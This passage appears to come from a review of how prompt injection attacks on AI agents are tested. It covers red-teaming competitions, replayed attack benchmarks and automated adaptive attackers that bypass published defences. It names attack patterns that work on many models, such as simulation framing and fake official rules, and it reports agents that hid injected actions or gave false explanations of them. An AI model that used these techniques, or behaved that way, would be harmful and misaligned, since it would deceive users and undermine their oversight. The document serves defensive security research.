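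Indirect attacks succeeded much more often than direct ones. The rates below are per user session, so they can be compared with one another but not with the per-attempt rates above.

| What the agent did wrong | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 29.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopted a goal that conflicts with its rules | none tested | 7.0% | 7.0% |
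| Produced prohibited content | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 36.8% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Any of these | 27.1% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

The gap is widest for prohibited actions. The medical clerk's policy forbids looking up other patients, whoever asks, but in one of the indirect scenarios, a calendar assistant has a tool for deleting events and no rule against using it, because users may want to delete their own events. Deleting a year's events is wrong only because the request came from a stranger's text, and the model cannot reliably identify where text came from. This difference would explain a higher rate for indirect attacks, but the comparison cannot prove it, because the direct and indirect scenarios also involved different agents and goals.

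### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The second competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, supplied most of the figures in the previous section. It offered $40,000 and lasted three weeks, and its 464 participants attacked 13 models using only indirect injections. Of its 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools for jobs such as shopping, healthcare and home automation, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard. The published rates exclude the four scenarios that belonged to a pilot wave.

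Each scenario begins partway through a conversation. The user has already given the agent a harmless task, and the agent has fetched material that contains a blank for the participant to fill. The forbidden action is always close to the agent's job. For example, the user asks an email assistant for urgent messages. The participant, who controls the text of a marketing email, has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

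The email attack would fail if the assistant mentioned what it had done, because the user could mark the message as unread. Dziemian and colleagues therefore required most attacks to stay hidden. They reason that users usually see only the agent's final response, and that the full record of its tool calls is too long for people to check. Dziemian (2026) argues in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that earlier research on indirect injection largely ignored whether attacks stayed hidden.

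Two judges applied the rule. The tool judge, a program, checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. The prompt judge, a language model, scored the agent's final turn from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and every score had to pass a threshold of 7. Concealment was always one criterion, and some scenarios also required the agent to give a false explanation of its actions. An agent that openly reported the injection scored 0 or 1 for concealment, and one that complied but hinted at something odd scored 4 to 6. Dziemian and colleagues based the threshold on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

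Neither judge was sufficient by itself. In one computer-use example, the injected text told the agent to buy three packs of coffee when the user had asked for one. The agent bought one pack and reported nothing suspicious, so the attempt passed the concealment test, but the tool judge detected that the attack had failed. Only 32 of the 41 scenarios used both judges. Seven used the tool judge alone and did not test concealment, so Dziemian slightly overstates the requirement by presenting it as a condition for every successful attack. "Hidden" also means only hidden from the user. A company that monitors its agents' tool calls might have noticed many of these attacks.

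The organisers tried to keep the models' reputations from affecting the results. In the 2025 Challenge, each model had a code name, such as Polaris or Vega, that all participants saw, so they could have told each other which models were easy to break. In the Injection Arena, each participant saw a different set of names, so participants could not use them to share what they had learned about a model. The website listed the names alphabetically and preselected the first, which made the preselected model effectively random.

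### Results by setting and over time

The overall rates, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, combine all three settings. Attacks succeeded most often against agents in tool use (4.8%), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). Tool use was the weakest setting for most models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 failed in 1.1% of attempts in computer use and 0.6% in tool use. An overall rate can therefore mislead a company that wants an agent for one kind of work.

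Breaks accumulated almost in proportion to attempts for every model. Dziemian takes this to mean that more effort from attackers always produced more breaks, with no plateau. That description is fair, but a plateau would have been surprising. In an ordinary bug search, discoveries slow down as developers fix the easy bugs. Here nobody repaired the models during the competition, and a participant who found a working attack could adapt it to another scenario or model. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so adapted attacks still counted.

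The straight lines therefore show that participants had not run out of ways to score, but not that they kept finding new weaknesses. The lines for several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a steeper stretch between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that someone had found an effective strategy and reused it. Counting distinct strategies over time would better show whether participants were running out of new weaknesses to find.

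### Capability and robustness

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was weak and negative (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to break. If capability and robustness were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear in about 30% of samples of this size.

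With only 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.74 to +0.29, which may be too narrow because it treats models from the same company as independent. The data are therefore compatible with capability protecting strongly against attacks or not at all. Dziemian's summary, "Smarter ≠ safer", is right that a high capability score does not guarantee security, but the competition did not establish that capability makes no difference.

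Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more for robustness than its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Within a family, the more capable model was usually more robust. Opus 4.5 was more robust than the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier.

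The 2025 Challenge had similar results. GPT-4.5, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o, had a rate of 2.58%, compared with 2.41% for GPT-4o. More reasoning did not reliably help either. It lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate from 1.61% to 1.47%, but the version of OpenAI's o3-mini that reasoned for longer did slightly worse than the standard one (4.75% against 4.23%). A model's release date also predicted its robustness poorly.

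Part of the difference between model families may come from the competitions themselves. Gray Swan gave the Challenge's sponsors its full set of attacks, which they could use to test and improve later models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all sponsors. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did well in the Injection Arena, but Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last.

### What paid attackers can discover

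People with an incentive find failures that a test's designers did not foresee. For example, the Challenge's organisers admit that some judging errors arose from edge cases they had not anticipated in their success criteria. In the Injection Arena, the participant whose 63 nearly identical attacks worked on nine models had found a single template that presents the situation as a simulation. CAISI argues that competitions are especially useful for models that already resist known attacks, because people keep looking for something new.

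The organisers choose one forbidden action for each scenario, and participants look for new ways to cause it. A participant who made the medical clerk do something else harmful would have earned nothing. A competition can therefore uncover unexpected ways to cause a failure the organisers had already imagined, but it is much less likely to uncover a kind of failure that nobody had thought to list.

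Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, make this point more generally. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and concluded that instructions implicitly limit which harms an exercise can reveal. They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises, including the 2025 Challenge, for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker followed each of the 45 versions, making 22,500 attacks in total across five models.

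The attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they were moderately specific. Instructions with examples had higher success rates, and those with explicit definitions of harm had lower ones. Competition scenarios usually define success in detail because judges need clear criteria, and this might reduce the number of successful attacks. However, the attacker in these experiments was a language model, and people may respond to instructions differently.

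### Who takes part and where they spend their effort

The participants are volunteers. Gray Swan admits only adults, bars people in Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria and Cuba, and requires participants to write every attack by hand. The prizes are small for the work involved, at about $2.80 per break in the Challenge and $4.60 in the Injection Arena. In the Challenge, 161 of the almost 2,000 participants won money, and the top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. These terms suit enthusiasts and people who want to work in the field. A criminal who could empty a company's bank account would have far more reason to persist, and could use software to write and send attacks.

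The 50 most active participants in the Injection Arena, about a ninth of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. The published rates therefore mainly reflect what a few dozen people achieved. Larger prizes may attract other participants. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a $300,000 prize fund for the contest's relaunch in October 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now counts 19 public competitions.

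Earlier security contests also had this problem. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016) describes a contest in which teams look for flaws in one another's programs and then fix their own. It warns that attackers may lack time or skill, examine some programs less closely than others, or go for easy or duplicate bugs. It suggests paying everyone in proportion to their score instead of rewarding only the leaders. The Challenge did this by dividing $45,000 among participants according to their breaks, but those who earned less than $100 in total received no payout at the time, which limited the incentive for casual attackers.

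Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that effort was uneven, but report that most models faced a similar number of attackers and that this number had no clear relation to a model's ASR. This is good evidence that the models' ranking does not simply reflect how many people attacked each one. It is weaker evidence about individual scenarios, since the same 150 people could have spent hours on one and minutes on another. The organisers plan to design later rounds to reduce the imbalance.

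Hiding names also cannot remove every bias. Anthropic, whose models did best in both competitions, proposed the Injection Arena and advised on its design, and other companies with models in the competition helped develop scenarios. Nothing suggests that any of them biased the results. But developers may find it easier to think of dangers they have already trained their models to resist, so an independent set of scenarios would be a useful check.

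### Simulated tools and missing safeguards

The agents worked in simulated environments. In the Injection Arena's tool-use scenarios, a language model generated some of the tool results and the organisers had prepared the rest. The coding scenarios were more realistic, with copies of real software projects and conversations based on real transcripts, and they had the lowest ASR. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this may be because realistic transcripts look more like the examples used in safety training. If so, rates from artificial settings may overstate how often agents fail in real work. But the coding scenarios also differed in their tasks and forbidden actions, so realism may not be the cause. The organisers plan to use more real transcripts and tools.

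In the Injection Arena, the agent always received the participant's text before its turn began. A real attacker who plants text on a web page cannot be sure that the agent will open it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested how an injection's position affects its success, using an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. The injection succeeded in 60% of runs when it appeared at the agent's first step and in none when it appeared at the fifth, though these percentages are rough because the test used only 20 scenarios. The test separates runs in which the agent read the injection and ignored it from runs in which the agent finished before reaching it. Attackers in the Injection Arena never faced the second kind of failure.

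Commercial products often surround a model with filters that screen its input or output for attacks. Dziemian and colleagues excluded these filters from their study and asked companies that apply them by default to turn them off. Their results therefore describe models without filters, and a product that adds filters to the same model may resist attacks better. LLMail-Inject, by contrast, had attackers try to get past particular defences. That design is closer to what a customer uses, but makes it harder to tell how much protection comes from the model itself.

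The Injection Arena also ran most models without extended reasoning, so that models lacking the feature would not be at a disadvantage. The exceptions were Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Customers often use reasoning for difficult tasks, and the results from the 2025 Challenge are too mixed to predict its effect with confidence. The organisers say they will test models with and without it in the next round.

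### Whether the rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks because participants knew more than most real attackers would. Participants could also watch the agent's response and try again. The missing filters and the guaranteed exposure are further reasons to treat the rates as an upper bound.

Participants' knowledge advantage over real attackers is smaller when anyone can buy the agent. An attacker can open an account with the same product, test emails on it, and send the most effective one to a victim. The attacker still doesn't know the victim's private messages, but can learn how the agent behaves and what tools it has. Such an attacker might also obtain the full description of every tool, which participants did not have.

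The concealment rule, however, pushes the rates down, as the previous section showed for Opus 4.5. Someone who tricks an agent into making an irreversible payment may not care whether the user finds out a minute later. For that attacker, the relevant rate is how often the agent takes the forbidden action, concealed or not. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice the published 8.5%. The published rates are therefore not an upper bound for attackers who don't need to go unnoticed, even if they get only one turn.

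The Injection Arena also limited attackers to one turn. The agent could make several tool calls in response to the injected text, but the attacker could not add anything further. Participants could revise an attack and try it on a fresh copy of the conversation, but they could not build on a partial success within an attempt. A real attacker might send a second email that refers to the first, or change a web page between the agent's visits. Dziemian and colleagues say that they did not study such attacks, and that attacks which escalate over several steps have had some success elsewhere. They limit their claim to single turns, so the 0.5% and 8.5% figures are not ceilings for an attacker who can keep the exchange going.

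There is little evidence on how much extra turns would add. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), one injection failed in all five trials against a group of cooperating agents, but succeeded in three of five when the attackers repeated it up to 15 times. With so few trials, this difference could easily be chance. The direct scenarios of the 2025 Challenge allowed longer conversations, and participants broke the medical clerk's rules in one of them, but direct attacks had a lower ASR than indirect ones. Because the scenarios also differed, this comparison cannot show whether the extra turns helped. A fair test would give the same attackers the same scenarios and the same total number of messages, and compare a single long conversation with many fresh ones.

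## Replaying collected attacks as a fixed test

A competition takes weeks and costs tens of thousands of dollars, so nobody can hold one for every new model. Organisers can instead keep the attacks that worked as a fixed test set and send them unchanged to each new agent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* puts the cost of running the models for its replays at around $1,000. Every model also faces the same attacks, which removes the uneven effort that complicates competition results.

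### From competition attacks to a test set

The 2025 Challenge produced about 62,000 breaks, including some that its judges should have rejected. To build the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from these breaks, the organisers had a stricter language-model judge re-examine them. The judge's instructions required a low score when in doubt and excluded known loopholes, such as attacks in which the participant supplied the forbidden content and the agent merely repeated it.

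The organisers then took up to five attacks for each combination of scenario and model, giving 4,700 attacks across 44 scenarios. The maximum for 22 models would be 4,840, so most models must have contributed almost equally. The organisers ran the attacks on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

For the Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues took the breaks that the competition's judges had accepted, removed exact duplicates, and sampled up to nine attacks per combination. This gave them 2,679 attacks in 41 scenarios. They ran these on the 13 original models and two others, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that cannot process images.

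Indirect injections are easy to replay because the attack is a single passage in a document. Some direct attacks in ART extend over several messages, and for these the replay keeps the whole conversation up to the agent's final turn, including the earlier replies of the model originally attacked. The new model therefore continues a conversation in which it appears to have cooperated already, and the test doesn't measure whether it would have refused at an earlier message.

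### Scores on the two sets

ART counts a scenario as broken if any of k attacks works. With one attack, models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most failed in close to 100%, and nearly all models failed in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attacks. The set has about 107 attacks per scenario, so 100 attacks use almost all of them. About five per scenario had already broken the same model there, but they cannot explain the whole result, because the set also worked well against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, and none of its attacks were collected from those models.

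On the injection set, the success rate per attack ranged from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba. These rates are much higher than the competition's (0.5% for Opus 4.5) because the set contains only attacks that had already worked on some model. The models ranked in broadly the same order as in the competition. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came last in the competition by a wide margin, but on the replayed attacks its rate of 45% was slightly better than those of Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had a rate of 16%.

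### Which attacks transfer

An attack transfers if it succeeds on an agent other than the one it was written for. In the injection set, transfer depended strongly on which model the attack had first succeeded against.

| Model the attacks first broke | Attacks in the set | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44% to 81% |
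| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

None of the 276 attacks succeeded, but by the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, or higher if many of the attacks resemble each other. Even so, this result is very different from the results for the attacks that broke Opus 4.5.

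Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit a more fundamental weakness to overcome strong safety training, and that other models share this weakness. Attacks on vulnerable models can rely on simpler tricks that robust models have learned to resist. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same pattern in ART and proposes using transfer as a rough measure of an attack's strength. It also found that models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tend to fail on the same attacks.

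But the scenarios may account for part of the pattern. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and those may be easy to break on any model. The 276 attacks on Qwen3 VL must come from at least 31 scenarios, since each could supply at most nine. Comparing the two groups of attacks within the same scenarios would show how much of the difference comes from the attacks themselves. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which Dziemian and colleagues say may have inflated the transfer rates.

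### Universal attacks and shared weaknesses

Some attacks work in many scenarios and on many models with only a few words changed. To find these universal attacks, Dziemian and colleagues converted each successful attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, linked attacks with very similar numbers, and kept the linked groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest of the five resulting groups consists of the 63 simulation attacks described earlier and covers 21 scenarios. The other four each cover three to eight scenarios.

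ART contains similar templates. One is a single message into which the attacker inserts the harmful request. It succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on both Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R.

Most of the groups in the injection set make the attacker's text look authoritative, for instance by presenting it as new official rules. Whether models from different companies treat a passage as an instruction apparently depends partly on its format and tone. That would be expected, since the models are trained to follow instructions but have no reliable way to tell where text came from. Dziemian and colleagues also suspect a weakness in the parts of training that the models share.

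The number of scenarios a template covers is a poor measure of its power. In four of the five groups, one participant wrote every attack, so the count partly reflects how often that person reused the template. Other templates might work in as many scenarios if somebody tried them.

An operator who uses one company's model to check another's gets less protection if the two models share weaknesses. If each model misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, 1% of attacks will get past both. If the misses overlap, up to 10% will.

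### How the source models bias a set

The injection set consists mostly of attacks on vulnerable models, because robust models had too few successful attacks to provide nine per scenario. The set includes 344 attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 on Opus 4.5. The seven models with the most attacks account for 70% of the set.

This makes the set easy for robust models. Opus 4.5's 2.5% rate corresponds to about 67 successful replays, and at least 22 of them must have come from its own 44 attacks, so the other 2,635 attacks worked on it less than 2% of the time. A set made only of attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 would have produced rates of 44% to 81% for the other models. Scores depend heavily on where a set's attacks came from, so scores from sets with different mixtures of sources are not comparable.

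Older models also have a disadvantage, because the set includes attacks selected for having broken them. None of the attacks were selected for having broken a new model such as Gemini 3 Pro. In this case the effect is too small to explain the new model's better score. Even if all 344 attacks collected from Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked on that model again, the success rate of the remaining attacks against it would still be 37%, more than twice the rate for Gemini 3 Pro.

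### Why an attack can fail on the model it first broke

Up to half of the attacks that had broken a Claude or GPT model failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can produce different responses. In some scenarios another model generates the tool results, which can also vary, and the judge may score the same borderline response differently from one run to the next.

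Selecting attacks because they worked once makes them more likely to fail on replay, since some of them worked by luck. Suppose participants try 1,000 attacks on a model, once each. Fifty of them work 80% of the time, and the other 950 work 2% of the time. The participants will record about 59 successes, of which about 19 come from the attacks that rarely work. If the organisers replay all 59, about 55% will succeed, even though the model has not changed.

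The remedy is to run each attack several times, both before adding it to the set and when testing a model. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack once per model because of the cost, and say repeated runs would give more stable results.

In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) did repeat their attacks. They invented ten agents, gave each three levels of protection, and invited the public to attack them in an online game. The 947 players wrote roughly 194,000 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. Bazinska and colleagues resubmitted every successful attack to all seven models in the game and kept those with the highest average scores, which favours attacks that are repeatable and transferable. The 210 they kept form the b3 benchmark, which runs each attack five times on the model under test.

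### Test sets written by researchers

Researchers wrote b3's scenarios and the public wrote its attacks, while in older test sets researchers wrote both. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. According to *SecOPD* (2026), the current version has 949 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal: 560 in an office workspace, 144 in banking, 140 in travel and 105 in the chat program Slack. AgentDojo was designed as an environment for writing new attacks, but many studies just replay a standard attack that comes with it.

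*InjecAgent* (2024) tests injections that arrive through outside tools and groups them by type of harm. WASP tests agents that browse the web. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites original success rates of 16% to 86% for WASP, but those rates are for models released by early 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest.

Several recent models have attack success rates near zero on AgentDojo's standard attacks. As an earlier section noted, GPT-5.5 had a rate of 0.0% without any added protection. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a rate of less than 10% for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A test is saturated when nearly all agents score so close to the best or worst possible value that it no longer distinguishes between them. AgentDojo's standard attacks are approaching saturation for the strongest models.

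A score of zero may also have little to do with security. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found that none of the attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under AgentDojo's default instructions, but the model often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. The researchers had to tell the model that it had enough information to act before they could properly test its resistance to the attacks.

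Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* how much a score depends on where the attack appears. They ran 13 models on AgentDojo and placed the same text either in a tool's output, as usual, or in the tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. GPT-5.4 never failed in 403 runs with the attack in the output, but it failed in 18% to 41% of runs, depending on the setting, when the attack was in the description. GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable to attacks in outputs, with average failure rates of 55% for outputs and 7% for descriptions.

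Moving the attack text reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models, or 45%. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so a model's rank on one test was almost no help in predicting its rank on the other. The experiment used one main family of attack texts, and some models had only 25 runs in a setting, so the exact figures are uncertain. An attacker needs more access to alter a tool's description than to send an email, but an operator who installs tools from outside suppliers is exposed to both kinds of attack.

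b3 covers a wider range of attacks, including direct ones and malicious tool descriptions. It freezes each agent at the moment when the model reads the attack and scores only the next output, on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes the test cheap, but it cannot measure how likely a real agent is to reach that moment. Among 34 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning came first. Reasoning helped most models, in contrast to the mixed results of the 2025 Challenge. The published ranking ends with models from late 2025, so it gives no direct evidence about current ones.

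Bazinska and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling repeated runs of the same 210 attacks, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from choosing those attacks. They checked the effect of that choice separately by varying the selection and found that the ranking stayed stable, although the quality of the attacks mattered more than anything else they varied.

### Judge errors

A fixed set preserves the mistakes of the judge that selected its attacks. If the judge wrongly counted an attack as successful, that attack may fail on every replay, which makes all models look slightly safer, or the judge may repeat the mistake each time, which makes them look worse.

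*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that such mistakes can be common when the judge is a language model. The researchers attacked four open chat models and collected 6,642 responses that one automated judge had classified as harmful. Human raters considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On average, four other automated judges matched the human labels only slightly more often than chance.

These figures exaggerate the error rate for ordinary use, because the sample left out the obvious refusals that the first judge recognised correctly. But the sample does resemble a fixed test set, since both consist of responses that a judge has accepted as successes. Attacks that make thousands of tries are especially prone to false breaks, because each try is another chance to fool the judge. This is a good reason for ART's second, stricter judging.

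Agents are easier to judge than chatbots when the forbidden action is a tool call that a program can detect. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo checks the state of the simulated environment after each run, for example to see whether money has moved. Persuasive text cannot sway this kind of check, but the check can be too strict about what counts as a successful attack. *Render Before Reading* points out that AgentDojo's check requires the correct details, so an agent that tries to send money to the attacker but enters the wrong amount passes the test. *Render Before Reading* therefore also reports a looser score that counts attempted harm.

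The scenarios can also contain errors. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill's contents. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that the agent then cannot complete the task, however well it resists the attack. This lowers the measured usefulness of even a perfectly secure agent.

### Whether models recognise a test

A replayed attack is a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and agent runs came from tests or real use. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI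 and Google did better than its predecessors.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question during ordinary work. Recognising a test also need not change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that the ability to detect a test and the tendency to act differently because of it can diverge substantially. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour.

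It is unclear whether a model that recognises a prompt injection test will score better or worse than it would in deployment. It may be more careful than usual, or it may conclude that nothing real is at stake and carry out the forbidden action. The largest group of universal attacks seems to encourage the second response by telling the model that it is in a simulation.

Attackers did worst in the Injection Arena's realistic coding scenarios. This is some evidence against the idea that models resist attacks mainly when they recognise a test, though these scenarios differed from the others in more than realism. A better experiment would put the same attack into a real record and an artificial one, and compare how often it succeeded in each.

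### What a good score shows

A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks shows that a model resists those particular attacks in the positions tested. Attacks that had broken other models worked on Opus 4.5 less than 2% of the time, but participants who could attack it directly succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. In the experiment by Sakib and colleagues, only two models had average attack success rates below 10% when the attack was in a tool's output, and both exceeded 10% when the same text was in the tool's description.

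A high success rate is stronger evidence than a low one, because a real attacker could copy the attacks that worked. The ART results therefore established that the agents of early 2025 were vulnerable, despite any flaws in the attack set. Replays can also show whether later changes to an agent have let an old attack work again.

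## Automated attackers that adapt to the agent under test

The attacks in a fixed test set stay the same however the agent responds, but a real attacker who fails can look at what the agent did, change the text and try again. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. Competition participants revise their attacks by hand. Programs can now revise attacks automatically, so testers don't need a new competition for every model.

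### The loop behind adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) sets out a four-step loop that most adaptive attacks follow. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each one by trying it on the agent, selects the most promising and updates its approach before proposing more. Against the recruiter's agent, a candidate text would be a line hidden in a CV. The loop ends when the agent sends an applicant's details outside the company or when the attacker's budget runs out.

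If the score records only success or failure, the attacker learns nothing until an attempt works, so the search is little better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a separate model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.4 points if the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted and up to 0.6 more if it fills in the right values. It counts an attack as successful only if the score is above 0.99, so partial credit guides the search without inflating the final result.

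Partial scores can also mislead the search. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase, because language models tend to continue a repetition. The higher score was not informative about the defence under test. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

Automated attackers differ mainly in how they produce new candidates:

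- Gradient methods use the target model's internals to calculate which changes of wording would make the desired output more likely. They need access to the model's weights, and Nasr and colleagues still consider them unreliable for text.
- Search methods keep a pool of earlier attempts. An algorithm picks some of them, usually the better ones, and a language model writes variations.
- In the simplest form of prompting by another model, there is no such algorithm. The attacking model reads the record of what has failed and decides for itself what to try next.
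- Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself. After each batch of attempts, training makes the model more likely to write texts like those that scored well. RL-Hammer, PISmith and GPT-Red are attackers of this type.

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can learn from a success or failure signal alone, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. Its weakness, according to Kurakin and colleagues, is that its attacks tend to resemble one another.

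### Twelve published defences retested

Nasr and colleagues, mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with these methods. Three of the defences change the wording of the prompt, three retrain the model on known attacks, four are filters, and two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

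Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, had a reported ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's stored attacks. The adaptive search reached an ASR of 96% against it. MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The search got past MELON in 76% of cases when the attacking model had no information about how it worked, and in 95% when it did.

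The table gives results for two models on 80 AgentDojo pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. The search could make up to 800 attempts at each pairing. "Tasks done" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with the defence in place.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: stored attack | Adaptive search | Tasks done | GPT-5 Mini: stored attack | Adaptive search | Tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
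| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting (marks off untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% | 75% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% | 66% |

The stored attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search broke the undefended model in three quarters of the pairings. PIGuard did best of the filters, but the Gemini agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it in place, so some of PIGuard's apparent security came from blocking legitimate work.

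Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues write that the prompt-based defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. A gap of 28 points in 80 pairings is too large to be sampling error alone, but the search varies a good deal from run to run. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would push the rate up again, which is plausible but untested.

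The comparison between stored and adaptive attacks also mixes the effect of adaptation with the effect of more attempts. The stored attack is a single template, while the search can try hundreds of texts, and repetition alone would have raised the success rate somewhat. Giving the stored template the same number of attempts would show how much of the increase came from adaptation.

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, where the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text. Their results are therefore not evidence against defences that enforce a plan outside the model.

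### Human attackers compared with the search

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The competition and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one participant succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69%.

That comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario, while the search had a single run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% (about 22 scenarios), compared with 69% (20 scenarios) for the search, which beat the other two. In 2025, one run of the search was therefore roughly as effective as a strong participant, but the participants together found attacks that it had missed.

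Success rates per submission would have been a poor way to compare them. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, participants succeeded in 9.3% of submissions without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter is very unlikely to make an agent easier to hijack, so the increase probably reflects how participants behaved. The competition paid $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge, and a participant who had found one working attack could keep submitting shorter versions of it.

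Kurakin and colleagues, all from Google DeepMind, write that human red teaming was close to saturation by autumn 2026. They cite the failure rates of recent Gemini models and some Claude models, which are below 1% on attacks from Gray Swan's Injection Arena. But participants wrote those attacks against older models, and the attacks were only replayed against the newer ones. The low rates show that this collection is becoming less useful as a test. They don't show what the same people could do if they attacked the new models directly.

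### The US government's hijacking tests

In the January 2025 experiment that raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attack success rate from 11% to 81%, CAISI and UK AISI wrote the new attacks for AgentDojo's office workspace. The final test used different user tasks, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the task it was written for. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments. CAISI concludes that a real attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the setting.

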